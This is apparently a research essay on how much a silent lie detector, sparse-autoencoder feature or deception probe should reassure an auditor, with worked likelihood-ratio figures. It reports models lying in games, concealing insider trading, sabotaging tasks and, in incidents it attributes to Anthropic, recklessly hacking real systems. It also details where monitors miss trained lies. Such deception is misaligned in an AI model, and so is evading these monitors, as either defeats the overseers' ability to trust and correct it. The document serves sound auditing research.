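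The base rate can mislead in the other direction too, because researchers usually test detectors on sets where lies are common. Cooney and colleagues built one test set of about 5,000 answers by asking each question twice, once with a prompt that encourages honesty and once with a prompt that encourages lying. An NPV computed on a set like that reflects the mix of honest answers and lies that the researchers chose. They instead report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't depend on the mix. But balanced accuracy doesn't determine the likelihood ratio. A detector with 73 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity has a balanced accuracy of 0.86, as does one with 99 percent sensitivity and 73 percent specificity, but a null result multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.27 with the first detector and by 0.014 with the second.

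### Finding out how often something rare happens

The rate of one lie in 1,000 was only an illustration. To estimate a real one, an auditor might try working backwards from how often the probe fires. If it fires on a share $q$ of all transcripts, then

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, $q$ is 1.072 percent and the formula correctly returns 0.1 percent, but this requires knowing the false positive rate $f$ more accurately than anyone is likely to. If the auditor believes $f$ is 0.9 percent when it is 1 percent, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.24 percent. If the auditor believes it is 1.1 percent, the estimate is negative. When lies are much rarer than false alarms, somebody has to check transcripts some other way.

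Anthropic carried out a search of this kind in 2026, after its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents across six test runs. It later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

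Six runs in 141,000 is about one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The smaller set consists of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. The larger set includes many other evaluations, training runs and logs. A base rate is therefore of little use unless its author specifies which transcripts it covers, and an auditor should choose a set that resembles the transcripts under inspection. Both figures are minimums because a search can miss cases, as the first search did.

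### A rare lie and a rare kind of model

The rate of lying per transcript is different from the prior probability that a model has a hidden goal. Suppose that, before any inspection, there is a 20 percent chance that a developer's training has produced a model with a hidden goal. Suppose also that a model with the goal lies about it in one of every 1,000 transcripts, and that a model without the goal never tells this lie. The probability that a randomly chosen transcript contains the lie is then 0.02 percent.

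If an auditor runs the probe on one random transcript and it does not fire, the probability that the model has a hidden goal falls only from 20 percent to 19.99 percent. A model with the goal tells the lie in only one of every 1,000 transcripts, so the probe would not fire on a random transcript 98.93 percent of the time if the model had the goal, and 99 percent of the time if it didn't. The transcript is now 99.995 percent likely to be free of the lie, but that figure should not be reported as confidence that the model has no hidden goal.

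The opposite substitution causes false accusations. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden goal, and uses this as the base rate of lies in transcripts, will conclude that each firing has a 95 percent chance of indicating a lie. At the actual rate of one lie in 5,000 transcripts, the probability is about 1.4 percent.

To draw a conclusion about the model, an auditor needs the sensitivity of the whole inspection, which is the probability that the probe would fire at least once on a model with the hidden goal. That probability depends on the prompts as well as the probe. The 73 percent figure is a rate per answer, so the auditor can't use it as the sensitivity of the whole inspection.

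### Where a prior about a model can come from

Nobody can count hidden goals in a large population of similar models, so a prior has to come from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives several reasons to think that a model trained with the company's current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently, but gives no probability.

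One reason to think Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have a harmful goal is experience with earlier models. Customers and Anthropic's own staff had used Claude Opus 4.5 widely, and Anthropic would have expected warning signs if that model had been pursuing such a goal. Claude Opus 4.6 is similar in training and capability. Anthropic adds that this argument won't apply to all its future models, since it requires a close and well-observed predecessor. It also notes that someone who poisoned the training data could change a model's goals even if nothing else had changed.

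Without the claim that the new model is similar to its predecessors, it takes many clean predecessors to justify a very low base rate. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ clean cases. Ten clean models would give 1 in 12, or about 8 percent, and it would take 998 to reach 0.1 percent.

A clean record is also a null result with its own miss rate. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide that getting caught was too risky and do nothing noticeable for months after release, though it considers this very unlikely for current models. It is also somewhat reassured by its limited interpretability work on earlier models. An auditor who adopts this prior and then adds a null result from a probe may be treating the two as independent evidence when they share a blind spot, because a probe that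 cannot detect a certain kind of goal would also have found nothing in the earlier models.

Training incentives are another source. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, so a task where gaining power helps could teach the model to seek power. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 its full training codebase and asked it to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for this danger. None scored above 18, excluding a few where the grading failed to run. An 18 is hard to interpret because Anthropic says it has no crisp definition of the narrowness it was trying to measure, and the grader was an earlier model from the same family.

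Anthropic also points out that such a model is hard to make on purpose. Its researchers had to use heavy-handed training to build a model organism with a consistent hidden objective, then adversarial training to stop it from readily confessing. This suggests that a small accident in training is unlikely to have the same result. However, the researchers did most of this work on models weaker than Opus 4.6.

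Observed incidents can raise a prior, but only for the kind of problem they reveal. Anthropic concluded that the models in the cybersecurity incidents had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet they were attacking was real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore direct evidence of recklessness but only weak evidence of a hidden goal. Anthropic's pre-release audits had also not indicated misalignment this severe, so anyone who had lowered their prior because earlier audits found nothing should now give those audits less weight.

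Anthropic's published risk ratings have risen over the year. The February report put the risk of catastrophic sabotage at "very low but not negligible". In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Its background expectations again included experience with prior models and potential sources of misalignment. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. These ratings can't serve as a prior for a hidden goal, because they describe the risk of catastrophe with safeguards taken into account, and a reader would have to decide whether "very low" means 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

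### Why informed people start from different numbers

Some of the disagreement comes from unequal access. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, while the public saw a version with passages removed. But people who have read the same text also disagree. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the company's August report that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone undetected, but disagrees about how much confidence to place in the company's ability to notice problems. Test runs had unintended internet access 141,006 times, with three hacking incidents among them, and Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Thezvi also argues that models' ability to recognize tests undermines those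 tests most when the model is dangerously misaligned, which would make audits least sensitive for the models that matter most.

Suppose two readers both begin with a 20 percent probability that a developer's training instills a hidden goal. They then learn that an earlier model from the same training showed no warning signs. One thinks a model with a hidden goal would show warning signs 95 percent of the time, and the other thinks 50 percent. If neither expects false warnings, the first reader's probability falls to 1.2 percent and the second's to 11 percent. An inspection of the new model then finds nothing, and both readers accept a likelihood ratio of 0.27 for that result. Their probabilities fall to 0.34 percent and 3.3 percent. The second reader's odds are still ten times the first's, because the inspection multiplied both by the same number.

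An auditor can't settle this disagreement by choosing a prior for everyone. It is better to publish the likelihood ratio, which readers can apply to their own prior odds, or the results for a range of priors, as in the table of predictive values above. For a specific claim, the auditor can also publish the highest prior at which the result supports it. For example, with a likelihood ratio of 0.27, a null result brings the probability below 5 percent for anyone who started below about 16 percent. Readers who started higher need more evidence.

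### How sensitive a detector has to be

The same calculation can run backwards. Someone who starts with a prior $p$ and wants silence to bring the probability down to a target $t$ needs a sensitivity of at least

$$s = 1 - (1-f)\,\frac{t/(1-t)}{p/(1-p)}$$

To lower the probability from a prior of 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) to a target of 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19), a null result has to multiply the odds by 4/19, or 0.21. With a 1 percent false positive rate, the miss rate can be at most 20.8 percent, so sensitivity has to be at least 79.2 percent. The table gives the required sensitivity for other priors and targets at the same false positive rate.

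| Prior | To get to 5% | To get to 1% | To get to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | already there | 81.0% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| 20% | 79.2% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The false positive rate hardly affects these figures. If it rose from 1 percent to 10 percent, the sensitivity needed for a null result to lower the probability from 20 percent to 5 percent would rise only from 79.2 to 81.1 percent.

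Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors, that they will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims such as a 95 percent probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The strong hope corresponds to the 5 percent column. Their best single-layer detector that doesn't read the model's written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on GLM 5.1, which they had prompted to lie. They consider this insufficient for the strong hope. If the detector's specificity was 99 percent, its sensitivity was 83 percent. If the same rates held for hidden goals in whole models, a null result would bring a reader who starts at 20 percent to just below 5 percent, but would leave one who starts at 50 percent well above it.

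Showing that an inspection is this sensitive on whole models requires testing many of them. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms. If an inspection flagged all 13, and they counted as independent cases, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its sensitivity was at least 79 percent. That is barely enough for a null result to lower the probability from 20 percent to 5 percent. Lowering it from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would require testing about 335 models with no misses. The 13 organisms are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because they come from seven designs trained on two closely related base models.

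## How often do sparse-autoencoder features miss what they are named for?

An SAE gives an auditor thousands of ready-made detectors. To check a model for deception, they can search a public directory for a feature labeled "deception" and see whether it fires, without collecting examples or training a probe. But the feature needs a sensitivity of about 79 percent for its silence to lower the probability of a problem from 20 percent to 5 percent, and the label doesn't show whether it is close to that sensitive.

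### What a label leaves out

Researchers usually have a language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, then check whether a language model can use the description to predict where the feature fires. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that fires on the name "Tom", but only after the word "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the dataset without "Hello", the description will probably mention only "Tom", and it will get a perfect score because the test texts never include "Tom" without "Hello" either. The paper also compares real descriptions with text patterns that it treats as the truth about when each feature fires. About half the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

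When a feature's label is too broad, finding the feature inactive seems more reassuring than it should. If a feature labeled "Tom" activates only when someone says hello to Tom, a reader who trusts the label will take inactivity to mean that nobody mentioned Tom, when perhaps someone mentioned him without saying hello.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) explains why researchers check a feature's false positives much more often than its misses. They can find out how often the concept is present when the feature fires by reading the texts where it fired. (Anthropic calls this rate specificity, but it is the positive predictive value from the previous section.) To find out how often the feature fires when the concept is present, they need a fair sample of texts containing the concept, including those where the feature didn't fire, and someone has to decide which texts contain it.

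### Measuring sensitivity without a label

When a feature fails to fire on a text that fits its label, the fault may lie with the feature or with the label. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by never writing a label. Their method has four steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of ordinary text for passages that activate the feature, and keep 15 of them. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a sample weighted by strength. Each passage is cut to the activating token plus ten tokens on either side.
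2. Show the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and have it write ten new ones that share whatever the originals have in common.
3. Run the new passages through the model and the SAE.
4. Count the share that activate the feature. This is its sensitivity.

In early trials the researchers also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatically generated description of the feature. The new passages then activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

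They tried the method on an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Most features did well. The descriptions of 1,347 features predicted their activations well enough to earn an interpretability score of at least 0.9, so these features would have passed the usual check. But 82 of them (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (just under 2 percent) with 0.2 or less.

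To test whether the generated passages failed to activate features because GPT-4.1-mini had written bad imitations, the researchers had people compare single passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79 percent of these failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that had activated the feature. They called only one of the 62 failed passages unrelated.

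Ten passages per feature are enough to estimate an average over many features, but they give a much less precise estimate for any one feature. A feature that fires on all ten could still have a miss rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in all seven types of SAE they tested. So an auditor who moves to a larger SAE in search of a more precise deception feature should expect that feature to miss more examples of deception.

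To see what these numbers do to a null result, assume a false positive rate of 1 percent, which the study did not measure. For a sensitivity of 0.86, about the average in the widest SAEs, the likelihood ratio of silence is

$$\frac{1-0.86}{1-0.01} \approx 0.14$$

so silence lowers a 10 percent probability that the property is present to 1.5 percent. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 is no better than the 20 percent detector described earlier, whose silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.81 and lowers the same probability only to 8.2 percent. Both features could have clear labels and interpretability scores above 0.9, so an auditor who hasn't measured sensitivity can't tell which one they are using.

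### The features that the study left out

These figures cover only a selected group of features. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature without 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, which excludes features that fire less than about once in 133,000 tokens. They also dropped features that fired on less than 90 percent of their own shortened passages. That left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from the million-feature SAE.

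The second filter was reasonable because a feature that stops activating when a passage is cut short may need the missing context, and it would be unfair to count that as a miss. But the filter had a large effect, raising average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98 across 112 smaller SAEs.

A feature for deception could easily fail both filters. Ordinary web text probably contains few examples of an AI model misleading its user, and whether "No, I did not" is a lie can depend on something that happened thousands of tokens earlier. The average of 0.86 for common features that need little context is therefore a poor guide to the sensitivity of a deception feature. I expect its sensitivity to be lower, but the study can't confirm that.

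*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures rare features by checking whether they stay active when someone paraphrases the text. It studies TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features on each input and set the rest to zero. Rewording a sentence can make a competing feature slightly stronger than the one an auditor is watching, so the watched feature is set to zero. According to the paper, some of these cases may not be misses, because some rare features may track exact wording, which a paraphrase changes.

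### Testing the concept in the label

Tian and colleagues test a feature on passages like those that already activate it. An auditor relies on the feature firing on whatever its label names, which is more demanding. In 2024, Anthropic tested this with features from its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026; first published 2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets and rated each from 0 to 10 for relevance to a feature's concept. The researchers then checked whether the feature fired anywhere in each snippet rated 9 or 10.

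The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not activate on most of the relevant snippets. The brain sciences feature, for example, did not activate anywhere in a passage on why axons fail to grow through scar tissue in the central nervous system. A fourth feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to test.

These results, which Anthropic presented as preliminary, suggest that several features together represent a broad topic. When the brain sciences feature was inactive, the researchers could often find another relevant feature that was active, such as one that fires near the word "brain". For tourist attractions, a different feature from the one they had originally highlighted fired on every snippet rated 9 or above. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes features related to deception and other dangers, but calls them only plausibly useful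 for safety.

How often features miss also depends on the language and script of the text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Gemma 3 27B features whose labels described content and which fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features missed the same meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Serbian written in Cyrillic as in the same text written in Latin script.

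The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because Karne chose features that had already fired on the English original. Karne also read only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired only on an earlier token counted as a miss. Still, the labels didn't distinguish the features that failed in Serbian from the others. An auditor who has tested a feature only in English shouldn't assume that its failure to fire means the same thing in other languages.

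### Feature absorption

Some misses follow from the way SAEs are trained. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature of Gemma 2 2B that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A feature specific to the word "short" fires instead.

To see why, let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short". On the word "short" the activation contains both:

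$$h = u + v$$

An SAE can reconstruct this with two active features, one contributing $u$ and the other $v$. Or the "short" feature can contribute $u + v$ by itself while the "starts with S" feature stays at zero. Both solutions reconstruct it equally well, but training favors the second because it uses fewer active features. Combining the contributions never causes an error, since every occurrence of "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this "absorption" of the general feature by the specific one.

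The model still has the information. When the researchers set the "short" feature to zero, the model became much worse at identifying the word's first letter. Setting the feature to zero had little effect if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from it. So the model was relying on the property that the silent feature seemed to track.

They also reproduced absorption in a toy dataset where they knew the true features. A general feature was present in 25 percent of inputs, and a specific one in 5 percent, always together with the general one. The SAE's version of the general feature fired only when the specific one was absent, so it detected 80 percent of the cases it should have. On paper, that rate is enough for a null result to lower an auditor's estimate that the feature is present from 20 percent to 5 percent. But the SAE's version missed every case of the specific kind, so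 an auditor worried about that kind would learn nothing from a null result.

In a hypothetical case of absorption, a feature for "hiding insider trading" could fire while the general "deception" feature does not. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption only on spelling, where they could check the right answer for every token, though they warn that it matters most for properties such as bias and deceptive behavior. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider SAEs and in those that allow fewer active features. They think their measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to cover some of those cases.

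Combining concepts can stop features from firing even without such a hierarchy. In toy experiments, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that some features that fired on a concept alone stopped firing when a second concept was present. Few unexpected features fired in their place. Combining the concepts may push a feature's score just below the threshold for firing. Real lies always involve other concepts, such as the subject of the lie and the person asking, but toy experiments can't show how often such combinations stop features from firing in a language model.

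### Deception features during a game of lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features labeled as deception while models were lying. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players hide which side they are on. Each model received an invented transcript of the earlier rounds and the role of Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. Other players then asked it directly whether it was a Liberal. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them. All 38 models lied at least once.

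The researchers used public SAEs to examine a Gemma 2 model's lies. Only a feature labeled as secrecy in interactions activated reliably. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples. They were also inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which a simulated stock trader conceals insider trading from its managers.

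If a feature is silent on most lies, its sensitivity is below 50 percent, and its silence can't reduce the odds of a lie by more than half. But the paper gives no firing rates for any feature, either on lies or on matching honest speeches, so readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio from it. An appendix also describes two of the supposedly silent features as "consistently flagged", but it is unclear whether this refers to their activations or to the keyword search that found them.

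Silence may have been the correct response for some of these features. One was labeled "misinformation in news contexts", and there is no reason for it to fire during a party game. Models were prompted to play ruthlessly to win, so a feature for sincere attempts to deceive might not fire on a bluff that the game calls for. Because the prompt mentioned deception explicitly, a firing would also have been hard to interpret. The samples were small, between 2 and 30 trials per model.

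In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B, meaning they forced the features' values up or down while the model wrote. This version of the game was about snails and slugs. Turning down any single deception feature did not stop the lies, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented lying, but it also made the model much less coherent. If the deception features were already inactive during the lies, as they were in Gemma, turning them down would probably change little.

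Another steering study had more success with the same model. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports an average truthfulness score of 0.44 when the researchers suppressed features related to deception and role-play, and 0.20 when they amplified them. The features evidently have some connection with truthfulness, but this doesn't show that they are sensitive detectors. A feature can change what a model writes when researchers force it on, yet be inactive when the model lies without steering.

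### One feature or many

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and compared activations across many features at once. The activation patterns separated responses in which Llama made the trade from refusals. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions", so they may have distinguished only trading from not trading, which wouldn't bear on honesty.

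In a larger test at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones even among the examples used to choose it. A classifier combining about 20 features could, but it did worse on unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. A probe trained on the full activations was almost perfect on both, with an AUROC above 0.99, so the activations contained information that no single feature captured.

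Some of the information was also missing from the SAE altogether. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations had an AUROC about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data than the ordinary probe. Further training the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between SAE features and the ordinary probe.

For deception, the loss may be smaller. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on the raw activations, using one layer of Gemma 2 27B and several kinds of lie. The SAE features gave no clear improvement, but they seemed to preserve the signal in the raw activations. The main exception was a setting called "harm-pressure", where SAE features improved some classifiers and appeared to help separate deception from overlapping safety-related signals. This comparison measures how well trained classifiers separate lies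 from honest answers, not how often a feature labeled "deception" fires on a lie. Training such a classifier also requires labeled lies, which an auditor could use to train a probe on the raw activations instead.

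## How often do deception probes miss a lie?

The easiest way to get labeled lies for training a probe is to tell a model to lie. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used such instructions to train their 2025 deception probe, and much of the later work reuses or varies their method.

### Training on instructions to deceive

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) train a deception probe on simple factual statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. They feed each statement to the model twice as if it were the model's own reply, once with the system prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They record the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, which leaves roughly "The blue whale is the...". They then fit the probe, a logistic regression,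 to predict from these activations which prompt the model received.

Both versions of each training example contain the same reply, cut off before anyone could tell whether the statement is true, so no example contains a complete lie. The probe can therefore learn only how the activations differ when the model is instructed to deceive. The method depends on the activations looking similar when a model deceives without being told to.

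Researchers often set the threshold using clean texts from a public dataset called Alpaca, which contains answers to everyday requests. The resulting false positive rate of 1 percent is guaranteed only for texts like these.

### What a calibration error does to a null result

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a sensitivity of at least 96 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying the calibration error described earlier, in which the threshold came from individual tokens instead of whole texts. With the threshold corrected, sensitivity on the roleplay dataset fell to 73.2 percent. For someone who starts at a 10 percent probability of deception, the correction has these effects:

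| | Sensitivity 96% | Sensitivity 73.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Firing multiplies the odds by | 96 | 73 |
| Probability after firing | 91% | 89% |
| Silence multiplies the odds by | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Probability after silence | 0.4% | 2.9% |

A firing is almost as strong evidence as before, but the probability of deception after a null result is more than six times as high. The evidence from a firing falls by about 1 deciban from 20, while the evidence from a null result falls from 13.9 decibans to 5.7. The likelihood ratio for a firing is proportional to the sensitivity, which fell by about a quarter. The ratio for a null result is inversely proportional to the miss rate, which rose from 4 percent to nearly 27 percent. When a detector's reported sensitivity is high, an error in that figure mostly changes how much a null result should count.

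The original 96 percent detection rate was real, though. The same scores can yield fewer detections only if the threshold was raised, so the old threshold must have flagged more than 1 percent of clean texts. An auditor could return to the old threshold to make a null result stronger evidence, but would get more false alarms than the advertised 1 percent.

According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper warned that the choice of threshold was unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly affect sensitivity.

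### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors. Two are activation probes: the instruction-pair probe just described, and their own did-you-lie probe, which reads the token where the model answers whether it lied. The third is a classifier based on how strongly the model leans toward yes or no on each of 50 questions unrelated to the conversation. The fourth is a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole transcript, including the written reasoning, and rates how likely a lie is.

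They first tested all four detectors on 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, that were prompted to lie about trivia. Every detector tended to do better on more capable models. The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 on a small Qwen model to 0.95 on several larger ones.

Cooney and colleagues then tested the 13 model organisms, which they had fine-tuned to hide a behavior and deny it. The three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning did much worse. The paper reports the drop using balanced accuracy (BA), which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If we assume that each threshold kept its 1 percent false positive rate on the test questions, sensitivity is $s = 2 \times BA - 0.99$.

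| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | Implied sensitivity | Probability after silence, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 71% → 5% | 3.2% → 9.6% |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 63% → 31% | 4.0% → 7.2% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 71% → 1% | 3.2% → 10% |

These sensitivities are rough estimates, because the balanced accuracies are medians over several model organisms and a threshold set on Alpaca may not give exactly 1 percent false positives on other data. Still, for trained lies, a null result from two of the three detectors would barely change an auditor's estimate of whether the model is lying.

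The judge that reads the reasoning did better, scoring 0.82. That score overstates its ability, because the researchers kept only responses in which the model's reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief, in effect selecting for lies that such a judge can catch.

To test whether the drop comes from the fine-tuning or from the kind of lie, Cooney and colleagues took the instructions behind one organism, which secretly assumes the user's gender, and gave them to an ordinary model as a prompt. The instruction-pair probe was at chance on this version too, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie is prompted or trained. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version but much lower on the trained one. Its miss rate on the prompted lie would therefore have badly underestimated its miss rate on the trained lie, even though the two had the same content and nearly the same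 wording.

Miss rates don't carry over reliably between similar models either. Cooney and colleagues retrained the instruction-pair probe on more varied data. On Qwen 3.6 27B its balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92, but on Qwen 3.5 27B, the previous version, it fell from 0.95 to 0.82. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the drop on Qwen 3.5 would raise the miss rate from 9 percent to 35 percent.

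A detector can score well on a mixed test set while missing one kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector for two Llama models that was tested on both lies the models were instructed to tell and lies they told unprompted. It separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely distinguished unprompted lies from truthful answers. Only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive responses were unprompted. A detector that caught every instructed lie and missed every unprompted one would therefore have a sensitivity of 96 percent on that set, yet a null result from it would be no evidence about whether the model lies unprompted.

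### What a probe may be tracking instead

One explanation for these failures is that the probes respond to something that usually accompanies lying in the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for this. They had three models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and answer questions whose true answers the models knew. Then they placed the true answer and the character's false one after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the prompt. Many of the probes failed, though a model playing a flat-earther counts as lying only if its answers are judged against its own beliefs rather than the character's.

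Their other three tests don't involve elaborate characters. In the first, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. A probe that tracks falsehood should score "[11]" higher, and one that tracks disobedience should score "(13)" higher. The second test uses a run of wrong answers, rewarded by a scoring rule, to make another wrong answer the most likely continuation. This catches probes that respond to unlikely text. In the third, the model plays someone who privately believes a falsehood but has no instruction to state it. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

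This could account for part of the drop on trained model organisms. Fine-tuning makes the false denial both the likely reply and the one that complies with training, so a probe that responds to unlikely or disobedient replies would then have nothing to detect. Neither study tests this directly.

Better training data seems to help. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with instructions, and the probe passed all three tests.

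### A larger dataset and larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues pursued the same idea on a much bigger scale. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of them contain a statement that contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply added at the end. Most of the text didn't come from the models they tested.

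They trained four kinds of probe on it. The simplest one averages the scores of linear probes at six layers, and a second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. A third, called EFC, uses the average activations across tokens and how the activations vary together. The largest, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that processes activations across both tokens and layers.

In one set of sabotage tests, an AI agent works on an ordinary task in a simulated computing environment while following secret instructions to do something harmful. After each action, the researchers insert a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for, and the probe reads the activations on the answer. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agent's visible actions. The gap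 was far wider at a fixed false positive rate of 1 percent, where the EFC probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3. The researchers set each threshold on the test data itself, which an auditor of a new system couldn't do.

They also tested the axial probe on the seven organism designs from Cooney and colleagues, plus their own Bird Labs organism. Here the probe had to tell an organism's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. Six of the eight gave these results:

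| Organism's hidden behavior | AUROC | Sensitivity at 2% false positives | Silence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects animals by dodging requests | 0.94 | 50% | 0.51 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.59 |
| Makes up citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.64 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.85 |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% | 0.53 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% | 0.77 |

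The other two have the highest and lowest detection rates, 94 percent for Bird Labs and 5 percent for a model organism that underperforms at math. The median over all eight is 40 percent, so when a probe doesn't flag a response, the probability of a lie typically falls only from 10 percent to 6.4 percent.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a method without a probe, asking the organism whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". At the same false positive rate, this method caught a median of 39 percent of the lies. It did better than the probe on both gender organisms and worse on the one that flatters researchers. An auditor who has already asked this question and detected no lie may therefore learn less from a null result from the probe than the probe's own miss rate suggests.

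On the seven shared organisms, the axial probe's median AUROC against honest answers to control questions was 0.94, and the did-you-lie probe's was 0.75. To find out what explains the improvement, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on their data, which reached medians between 0.74 and 0.86 at the deeper layers. If we take the best of those layers, the larger architecture accounts for 0.09 of the difference, leaving about 0.11.

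The most obvious explanation for the rest of the difference is training data. The did-you-lie probe was trained on questions about which country a city is in, while FIBS covers 28 kinds of material. But the two teams also used different test questions and honest controls, and Cooney and colleagues averaged over two base models. Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated the effects of these factors.

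The improvement looks smaller when we are interpreting a null result. The axial probe flags 40 percent of lies at a 2 percent false positive rate, while the did-you-lie probe flags an implied 31 percent at a 1 percent rate. The two figures come from different controls and thresholds, so the 9-point difference is only a rough guide. Either probe would miss most of the lies in a typical organism.

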